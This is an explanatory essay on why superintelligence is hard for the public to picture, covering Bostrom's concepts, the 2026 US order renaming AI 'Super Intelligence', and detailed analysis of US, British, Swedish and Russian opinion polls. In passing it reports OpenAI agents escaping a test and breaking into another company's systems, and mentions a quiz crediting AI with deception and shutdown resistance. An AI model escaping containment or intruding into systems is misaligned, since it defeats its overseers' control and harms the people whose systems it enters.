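# Public understanding of superintelligence: why it is hard to imagine and how to communicate it

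## What superintelligence means and what it is to take it seriously

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains, from physics and engineering to strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI. Researchers often call it ASI, for artificial superintelligence. It is still hypothetical, and they disagree about whether and when someone will build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the subject, thought the possible results ranged from the end of poverty and disease to human extinction.

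People who want superintelligence to get more public attention often say it gets little because most people know AI from chatbots and films, cannot picture a mind far above their own, and therefore dismiss the idea. They argue that a more concrete account would change people's minds. US surveys from autumn 2026 cast doubt on this explanation, since they find majorities worried that AI could threaten humanity, but they do not refute it. "Superintelligence" has had two meanings in American public life since September 2026, and a person can take it seriously in at least five ways, so respondents who say they are worried may not be thinking of artificial superintelligence (ASI) at all.

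### The concept and its neighbours

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

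Bostrom's definition is close to Good's. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, summarizes a superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas. This excludes a system that only slightly outperforms the best specialists, as well as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. The definition concerns performance and leaves open whether the system would be conscious or what it would want. Bostrom argued separately that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. Brundage illustrated it with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard.

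Examples from mathematics help to distinguish the related terms "chatbot" and "agent". A student who types a homework question into a chatbot gets an explanation back, and then types another question. The same underlying model becomes an agent when it is given tools and allowed to work through many steps by itself. It might take a conjecture, search the literature, write code that checks a few million cases, draft a proof, find a hole in it and try again. Both terms describe how a system works rather than how good it is, so an agent can be a poor mathematician.

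Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) are levels of ability. An AGI would match capable humans across most intellectual work, so it would be the equal of a good mathematician, solicitor, editor or engineer. An ASI would outdo the whole mathematical profession, solving problems that have been open for generations, perhaps with proofs that the best specialists need years to follow, and it would do comparable things in nearly every other field. A system that did this only in mathematics would not be an ASI. This matters in practice because AI ability is jagged. Systems do some tasks superbly and fail at others that look easier, so one system can be better than professionals in one subject and worse than a schoolchild in another. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so there will be frontier models every year,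 whatever their level of ability.

Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A good mathematician running at ten thousand times human speed would get through about 27 years of thought in a day. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of lesser minds that work together so well that they far outperform any existing team, such as a million good mathematicians who never duplicate each other's work or misread each other's notes. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, in the way that people are cleverer than other animals, so it would have ideas that the million mathematicians would never have.

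Someone can imagine the first two forms of ASI by picturing more hours to work or more colleagues, but there is no similar way to imagine the third. Bostrom, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. This comparison conveys how large the gap is, but not what a superintelligence would be like. Bostrom also thought that any one of the forms could in time create the other two, so the differences between them may matter more for imagining ASI than for the outcome.

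Good's explosion is a further claim, and a person can accept the concept of ASI and reject it. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. Past what Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so the effort grows as the system becomes more intelligent. If the effort rises in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises as fast as the effort, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate.

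The critics whom Brundage collected attacked different parts of this argument. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology, a rough measure of effort, is strongly related to how fast it improves. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, thought that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, meaning that recalcitrance could rise sharply. His objection put the very possibility of ASI in doubt, though he has since become one of the most prominent scientists to warn about the risk. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. If Hanson is right, ASI is still possible but unlikely to arrive suddenly in one laboratory.

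### The other "Super Intelligence"

In the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026), President Donald Trump told US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, applies to official correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers, as far as the law permits. Agencies need not rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

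The order defines "Super Intelligence" by referring to the definition of AI already in federal law, 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), so the new name covers the same technology as before. That definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. An ASI, if anyone built one, would fit this definition, but so does a great deal of software that nobody would call superhuman. Programs that suggest films seem to qualify, as does the software banks use to flag unusual payments.

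Trump's stated reason was that the technology has outgrown its name. He said today's frontier systems far exceed what scientists envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and that they "amplify human ingenuity", whereas the old name suggests imitation. This justification describes the most advanced models, but the definition covers everything. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes him as saying at the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" "makes intelligence fake". Hindustan Times also gave a political motive, which was to improve the image of a technology that many Americans blame for high electricity prices and lost jobs.

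Bostrom had little influence on the choice of words. On 19 September Trump had asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, but he ended up using none of the three. In another vote he held after the speech, 65% of more than 50,000 votes were for "super" rather than "superior", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

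Specialists objected mainly that the term already had a meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the move as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said that the term exaggerates what AI can currently do and doubted that it would catch on. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing" and pointed out that developers have a strong interest in such a label. A second round of criticism, about free speech, began on 28 November, when Trump scolded the Fox News anchor Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence" on air and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make his term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of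 ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, reported that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and could conflict with the First Amendment.

The same Saturday was the order's deadline for Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to send him draft legislation with a proper definition of "Super Intelligence". The order had given Kratsios 60 days to write a definition that reflected the advanced capabilities described in its opening, and to assess whether that definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory meaning of AI. By 4 December no news outlet appears to have reported that he had delivered the draft. This is weak evidence that he missed the deadline, because the order does not say whether the proposal will become public, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, had noted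 a month earlier. Only Congress can change the statute, and until it does, or until Trump issues a new instruction, "Super Intelligence" means AI.

Federal use of the term has meanwhile spread. An internal State Department cable extended the "super intelligence" wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The White House's page of presidential achievements, *Lead the World in SI*, credits Trump with making the country "the world leader in super intelligence" and attracting more than $2.7 trillion in "tech and SI investment". A reader who knows the word from Bostrom could think the page is about the race to build a superhuman mind.

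The overlap is a nuisance for pollsters. On 23 September, six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, which the article treated as "one type of AI". If a telephone survey in December asked, "Do you support a ban on super intelligence?", one respondent might think of machines that outwit humanity and say yes. Her neighbour might fear the same machines but say no because he has been listening to the president and thinks the question is about the program that helps him write letters. In print, capital letters and a space between the words mark the federal sense, but respondents can't hear them over the phone.

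The distortion can be large. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 10% of people believe superhuman AI already exists, and a survey asks whether super intelligence has arrived. If 30% of respondents take the term in its federal sense, and 90% of those correctly answer that AI is here, they add 27 percentage points to the "yes" total. The other respondents add 7, so 34% appear to hold a belief that only 10% hold. Partisanship may add to the error. The former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said that he would "immediately disregard" anything a backer of the phrase said, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, and a respondent who feels that way is giving an opinion of the president, not of AI. Pollsters can avoid most of this by describing the technology ("AI that far outperforms the best human experts in nearly every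 field") without naming it. Giving the name to a random half of the sample and the description to the other half would measure how much the name changes the answers.

### Five ways of taking it seriously

Bostrom wrote his book against what he called the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. Taking them seriously can mean several things. A person may have heard of ASI, though this has been harder to establish since September 2026, because recognizing the term no longer implies having encountered the idea. She may think ASI is possible. She may expect it within some period, such as ten years or her children's lifetime. She may have pictured its consequences and be able to say what would happen to her work, her government or her safety if it came. And she may act on it by voting, giving money, changing career or writing to a legislator.

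People often have some of these without the others. Imagine a voter in Ohio who turned against her congressman in November 2026 because a data centre near her house had raised her electricity bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. If someone asks this voter whether a machine could ever outthink the whole human race, she says it probably could, and she can describe how it would end from films she has seen. But she has no date in mind and has never thought of it as a question for this decade. She thinks ASI is possible and pictures it vividly, but she doesn't expect it at any particular time and does nothing about it. A pollster who asked only about AI and her vote would still count her among the most engaged people in the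 state.

The opposite combination, supporting action without expecting ASI soon, is common among researchers. Brundage wrote in 2015 that highly intelligent AI might be decades or more away, but that keeping it safe was hard enough to justify serious research at once. He also complained about newspaper pieces that tried to debunk the worries of Bill Gates and Elon Musk by listing what the AI of the day could not do. Those pieces were about timing, whereas Musk, who had just given $10 million for research on AI safety, was arguing for preparation. Bengio had plainly thought hard about ASI at that time and doubted that it was possible. That is also a way of taking the idea seriously, but asking people whether they are worried would not reveal it.

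### The argument under test

The explanation that campaigners and writers give for public indifference has five premises:

1. People form their idea of AI from what they use and what they watch.
2. That idea does not stretch to a mind above ours.
3. What people cannot picture, they discount.
4. The evidence warrants more attention to ASI than people give it.
5. Concrete communication closes the gap.

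The first three premises form a causal chain, so the explanation fails if any one of them is false. Films might give people a picture of superhuman machines that is wrong in its details but enough to frighten them, in which case the second premise fails for the same audience the first describes. The third is ambiguous because "discount" could mean a lower probability, a later date or less weight in a decision, and these correspond to different senses of taking something seriously. The Ohio voter discounts ASI only in her conduct, so a better mental picture would give her something she already has.

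The fourth premise is about the world, so the psychology of imagination cannot establish it. Someone convinced by Bengio's old argument for a wall could accept the first three premises and still reply that the public has reached the right conclusion through poor reasoning. People also have reasons for inattention unrelated to imagination, such as distrust of the companies that issue the warnings or more immediate worries like paying rent.

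The fifth can be true or false independently of the first four. A vivid scenario might raise concern among people who never had trouble picturing ASI, so a successful message would not prove the diagnosis. The scenario might also fail where the diagnosis is correct, if the audience pictures ASI clearly but takes it for fiction. Closing the gap is also a higher standard than raising concern. The gap is between the attention people give ASI and the attention the evidence supports, and a film that persuaded viewers that ASI would certainly arrive next spring would lead them to give it more attention than the evidence supports.

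## What surveys show about belief and worry

In October 2026, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News report on a poll by ABC, The Washington Post and the research firm Ipsos. Ipsos had asked a similar question for Reuters three weeks earlier, and 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Half of the Reuters sample were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the ABC sample chose a side, so the difference between the polls does not show that nearly a third of the country became positive about AI in three weeks.

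Survey researchers call an answer that someone makes up on the spot a non-attitude. Some of ABC's 42% may be non-attitudes, and others may be mild opinions that people keep to themselves when they have a way out. Superintelligence is a less familiar subject than AI, so the problem is probably worse there. The best evidence comes from a survey for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organization that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) the analysts sorted them by how well they did in a quiz on what AI can already do. The respondents also judged whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Among the high scorers, 79% called potential human extinction a good reason and 66% said so of a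 transformation of society and its values. Among the low scorers the figures were 48% and 50%. Few people who had thought about it would find a change in values a better reason than everyone's death, so many low scorers were probably guessing. (The quiz is not neutral, since it counts as correct the answers that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with FLI.)

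People also tend to agree with statements in polls, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. In May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 US adults whether AI poses risks to humanity. According to the Reuters report on Raw Story, 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. If 20% of respondents agreed but would also have agreed that AI poses no such risk, then only 41% held the view that 61% expressed. Pollsters could measure this effect by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement.

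In FLI's survey, about 73% of respondents supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Regulating it like software, which companies mostly release without seeking approval, ranked third among the approaches, ahead of an immediate pause at 64%, so at least 64% must have supported it. The two kinds of regulation are quite different, yet these figures imply that at least 37% of the sample supported both. Some of them may have thought that any rules are better than none.

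Survey answers are also hard to interpret when the questions don't define their terms. Since January 2021 YouGov has asked about a thousand US adults, twice a year, which of several statements about robots they most agree with. One statement, as worded in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), is that most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether "robot" includes a robot vacuum cleaner or ChatGPT, which has no body, and whether "intelligence" means fast arithmetic or good judgement.

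Some survey questions are so vague about timing and likelihood that almost anyone can agree with them. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Because the statement says "could" and "eventually", people can agree with it even if they think the chance is one in a thousand or expect no such threat for three hundred years.

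The institute had a cause, as does the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and sponsors choose the questions and the summary. Bryson Gillette wrote that Americans think the timeline for superhuman AI is "much longer" than for expert-level AI. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which summarizes the same answers, describes superhuman AI as only "slightly farther off". But a sponsor's interest does not make a result wrong. Quinnipiac University, which has no campaign on AI, got a figure close to the institute's three in four when it asked in 2026 about human survival.

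### Whether people expect it, and when

In YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will*, a poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023, 57% thought it likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. When YouGov repeated the question with 1,073 adult citizens in March 2024, 44% thought so.

This apparent growth in doubt may partly reflect a separate answer, that AI was already more intelligent than people, which 14% of the 2024 sample gave. The 2023 results include an answer given by 6% that is probably the same one. If so, the share who thought that AI would overtake people or already had fell from 63% to 58%, and the 2024 poll has a margin of error of about 4 points. People who think AI has already overtaken us are unlikely to mean ASI.

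YouGov asks the robot question with the same wording in Britain, so the two countries' results are easy to mix up. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (October 2023) reported that 50% of Britons thought robots would be able to develop higher intelligence than humans in the future, 19% thought they never would and 18% didn't know. The remaining 13% included those who thought robots were already ahead. In an earlier British survey by YouGov, 21% had said that robots were already ahead and 38% that they would be. If both British surveys used the same wording, Britons had become less likely to think robots were already ahead and more likely to expect it in the future, which suggests that at least some of them had been following the subject.

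A survey in Sweden asked for dates as well. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 took part. Respondents first said whether AI would or would not lead to each of six developments. Those who said it would then chose a period, from less than a year to more than twenty. The two questions closest to AGI and ASI came out like this:

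| Expected | AI that does all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligent machines beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| In 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| In 11–20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

About a third of Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence at some point, but fewer than one in ten expected it within ten years. A poll that asked only whether it would happen eventually would not have shown that most of the people who expected it thought it was more than ten years away.

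More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job, even though a machine that outperforms everyone should be able to do anyone's work. One explanation is that the question about jobs mentioned robots and covered all types of work, including plumbing and nursing. Someone might reasonably expect a machine to surpass every physicist at reasoning before it can do manual work. Another is that, for many respondents, the answer about superintelligence may express a general mood about AI rather than a belief about superintelligence in particular. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers, and 42% fell into a group in which most expected mass unemployment (70%), a serious decline of democracy (69%) and uncontrollable superintelligence (65%). In the largest group, 47% of the sample, the figures were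 21%, 14% and 11%.

The American figures from FLI's survey a year later could hardly be more different. FLI reported that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, against 3% of Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence in that time. Country and year explain some of this, but the surveys also differed in ways that would push the answers apart even in a single population:

- Swedes first had to say yes or no, and two-thirds said no, so they never saw the dates. Americans chose from a single scale that ran from "already exists" to "never", where rejecting the idea meant picking the last period on the list.
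- FLI's respondents read that companies including Meta and OpenAI have said they intend to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The Swedish question gave no comparable briefing.
- The Swedish question was about machines "beyond human control". Someone who expects superintelligence but also expects people to control it should answer no.

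However, few of FLI's respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had read that many researchers think it would.

An older American survey used a third question format, which can make the public's forecasts look early. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked 2,000 US adults for the probability that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answer was a 54% chance by 2028. That was remarkably early for 2018, but it may not have been a real forecast, because people who have no idea of a probability often say fifty-fifty, and many such answers would produce a median close to 54%.

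AI researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Fors Connolly and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in all tasks by 2047. When the survey asked instead about the automation of all occupations, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The Swedish question resembles the one about occupations, so the typical Swede's answer of "never" is better compared with 2116 than with 2047, which makes the disagreement between the public and the researchers smaller.

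So a survey can make the public seem to expect superintelligence sooner by asking for a probability, or for a date after a briefing, and later by first asking whether it will happen at all. Most people appear to accept that AI might surpass them one day, which is the second of the five ways of taking superintelligence seriously. The third, expecting it within some period, is weak or at least easily swayed. Knowing more about AI does not reliably lead people to expect superintelligence sooner. Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later than others did.

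### How many people worry

People can think a possibility is distant and still worry about it a good deal. In September and October 2026, four polls asked Americans about AI as a danger to humanity, and the results ranged from 33% in the ABC poll to 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the Quinnipiac poll's dates and sample. The other two polls were by Public First and Reuters/Ipsos. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the poll that Public First, a research company, did for Politico. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports the later Reuters/Ipsos poll of voters, and UDN's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gives its sample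 size.

| Poll | Sample | Answer | Share | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Anadolu Agency |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October | 3,526 registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% | Reuters |
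| Politico/Public First | as above | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% | Anadolu Agency |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | A high risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Politico/Public First | as above | Almost certain | 17% | Anadolu Agency |

The polls agree with each other more than their headlines do. Fewer people agree as the claim gets stronger, and when two pollsters asked about roughly the same strength of belief, they got roughly the same number. About a third of Americans think the danger is high, roughly another quarter think it is real but moderate, and a further tenth are concerned but don't go that far. News reports tend to omit these distinctions. Politico summarized its 63% as people who "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

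Stable totals do not prove that individuals have firm opinions. Philip Converse, the political scientist who introduced the idea of non-attitudes in the 1960s, interviewed the same people several times. He found that many changed their answers almost at random between interviews, while the totals hardly moved. To find out whether this happens with questions about AI and extinction, researchers would have to ask the same respondents again after a few months.

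The 17% of American adults who called it "almost certain" that AI will wipe out humanity may not all have meant it literally. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) found the same share among Trump voters and Harris voters. Far more people gave this answer than behave as if they believed it. Some do believe it, but many of the others may have chosen the strongest answer to express a strong dislike of AI, or may have been thinking of a very distant future.

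Some people who worry about AI fear human misuse more than a machine that outwits humanity. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about what people will do with them. A respondent who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about human survival without having thought about superintelligence.

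FLI's survey is the exception, because its respondents read a description of superhuman AI before they answered. The description defined it as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is nearly the definition of ASI, and gave examples such as planning that can outmanoeuvre human organizations. Of the respondents, 64% said that nobody should develop such AI, at least until it has been shown to be safe and controllable. This includes the 30% who said nobody should ever develop it. Two-thirds called potential extinction a good reason not to develop it. The description also mentioned "extreme risks", which may have caused some of this concern. But if people dismissed superintelligence as absurd, a one-paragraph description would hardly have turned most of them against building it.

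Wording matters most in questions about the most extreme outcomes. When YouGov asked in March 2024 about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 15% were very concerned and 24% somewhat concerned, a total of 39%. FLI cites 37% for the same concern in a YouGov poll of March 2025. Quinnipiac's 73% eighteen months later is almost twice as high, but its phrase "could potentially threaten" covers nearly anything, whereas YouGov's describes a definite outcome. Unless one of the questions is repeated, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from people changing their minds.

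People outside the United States share this worry. On 3–6 November 2026 the research company Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% said definitely justified and 41% rather justified, a total of 59% (which the newspaper rounds up to "more than 60%"), while 31% said exaggerated and 10% found it hard to answer. The question stated both sides, so agreement bias cannot explain every majority like this. Older Russians were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, against 49% of those under 30. In the United States, by contrast, young people seem more worried. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports a survey of 24–28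 September by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, against 60% of those aged 60 and over. The questions differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### What changed in 2026

Americans heard a great deal about dangerous AI in the summer of 2026, including OpenAI's admission that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. By late September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. Yet fear for humanity's future did not rise sharply on the only question about it that a pollster had asked before in a comparable form. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could get out of control, roughly the same share as in August 2025. In May 2023, 61% had agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, as Raw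 Story reported, although the wording may have changed since then.

Opinion of AI in general did get worse, but much of the change came before the summer. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little different from its March poll. The figure was 44% in April 2025, according to FLI, so most of the rise came by March 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who saw AI's impact on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That is the highest since the series began in March, but the rise is no larger than the margin of error.

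Some more specific worries grew more. UDN reports that 57% of voters in October 2026 thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes, up from 49% in August 2025. Common Dreams reported from another AP poll that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. People had learned more about drones and data centres in the meantime, whereas their opinion on whether AI might end humanity seems to have formed by 2023 and changed little since.

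The overall level of worry has stayed flat, but who is worried has changed. Raw Story reported in May 2023 that 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump agreed that AI could threaten humankind, against 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The questions and pollsters differ, so the exact reversal is partly coincidence, but the direction fits other results from that autumn. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 40% of Democrats told ABC that the risk of extinction was high, against 24% of Republicans. It would be strange for the two parties to change places in three years if worry depended mainly on whether people could picture a superhuman mind, because that ability changes much more slowly than party loyalty.

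### How much the worry weighs

In the ABC poll, extinction came last among the risks that respondents rated. Thirty-three per cent saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% for growing inequality. Respondents were judging likelihood, not importance, so someone who thinks extinction much less likely than job losses can still think it the more important problem because the harm would be greater.

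Losing control of AI ranks much higher when pollsters ask about importance. According to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. About as many said so of protecting workers. Respondents could call both important, so the result doesn't show which they would choose. In 2022 Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, made people choose by asking which worry about AI was the least important. "AI taking over the world" got 52% and "AI taking our jobs" 5%, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). This suggests that a widespread fear can still rank last, although Tidio asked before the warnings of the following years, and a chatbot company's survey is weak evidence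 about the public at large.

Open questions, which let people answer in their own words, are a better guide to what comes to mind without prompting. In a 2025 Russian survey, 27% named something to do with AI when they described what worried them about science, up from 15% a year before, according to RB.RU's *Треть россиян боится развития ИИ, половина не боится ничего* (2025). Military technology was second with 4%, and 49% said that no scientific discovery worried them. The 27% includes people who fear for their jobs as well as those who talked of robots enslaving humanity, so the share who thought of a superhuman machine must be smaller. When Russian Field asked Russians directly about fears of losing control a year later, 59% called them justified. Some of the difference is due to the time between the surveys, but much of it is probably because people can hold an opinion without having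 it on their minds.

The AP's interviews with survey participants give some idea of how the two fears relate. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his first concern was jobs, including his own, and described driverless trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. He then mentioned machines that kill people, which he knew from a film. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. His view may not be typical, but he does not dismiss the larger danger. The reason he gives for doing nothing about it is that he feels powerless, which a clearer picture of superintelligence would not change.

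Worry about jobs is more common and goes back further. In August 2025, 71% of 4,446 adults were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). In the October 2026 poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers. Fewer said so of long-standing political grievances such as competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) and illegal immigration (60%). The two questions differ too much to show a trend. None of the autumn polls compared the risk of extinction with dangers outside AI, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, so they cannot show how people rank it among threats to humanity.

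Support for slowing AI down is broad, but its size depends on the options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A slowdown was not an option in Politico's poll, where 48% said that AI was good enough already and development should pause, 31% said it should continue, and 22% didn't know. Many of those who chose a pause would presumably have chosen a slowdown if offered one. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans want to slow development, not stop it. Reuters found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, which leaves about a third without an opinion.

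The wish to slow AI down was already widespread when ChatGPT was a few months old. In the think tank's poll of July 2023, 72% favoured slowing AI down and 8% favoured speeding it up. In a YouGov poll that April, almost 70% favoured a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, according to Reason.

Most Americans do not seem to treat competition with China, the usual argument against slowing AI development, as decisive. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said the opposite. Slightly fewer than half of the AP-NORC sample thought competing with China was highly important, compared with 8 in 10 for human control, and Republicans cared more about the competition than Democrats. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if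 this slowed development. But these questions concern drawbacks for companies or the nation. The majorities might shrink if people were asked whether they would accept a slower cure for a disease in their own family or give up tools they use at work.

Data centres give opposition to AI a local target. Two-thirds of Americans told ABC that they opposed building new ones in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community, rising to 78% in rural areas. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters and 43% of Republicans supported limits on construction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a comment on the Politico poll, suggests that fear of extinction and hostility to data centres are two separate forms of opposition to AI. That seems plausible, since someone can object to a data centre's noise and electricity bill without any view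 on whether AI might one day outthink humans. To test this, a pollster would need to measure how often the same people hold both opinions.

The November 2026 midterm elections were a chance to see whether any of this affected how people vote. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the figure covers both subjects, so it does not settle the question. If the poll asked about them together, a voter who feared the end of humanity and a voter who disliked the noise from a local data centre could both have said yes. The other polls suggest that the second kind of voter was probably more common.

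## The AI most people meet and the AI that exists

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) comes closest to testing the argument's first premise, that people form their idea of AI from what they use and watch. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults to name in a few words the first "type of artificial intelligence (AI)" that came to mind. Chatbots, named either in general or by brand, were the most common answer, at 29%. About one in ten people named robots or science fiction, including the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

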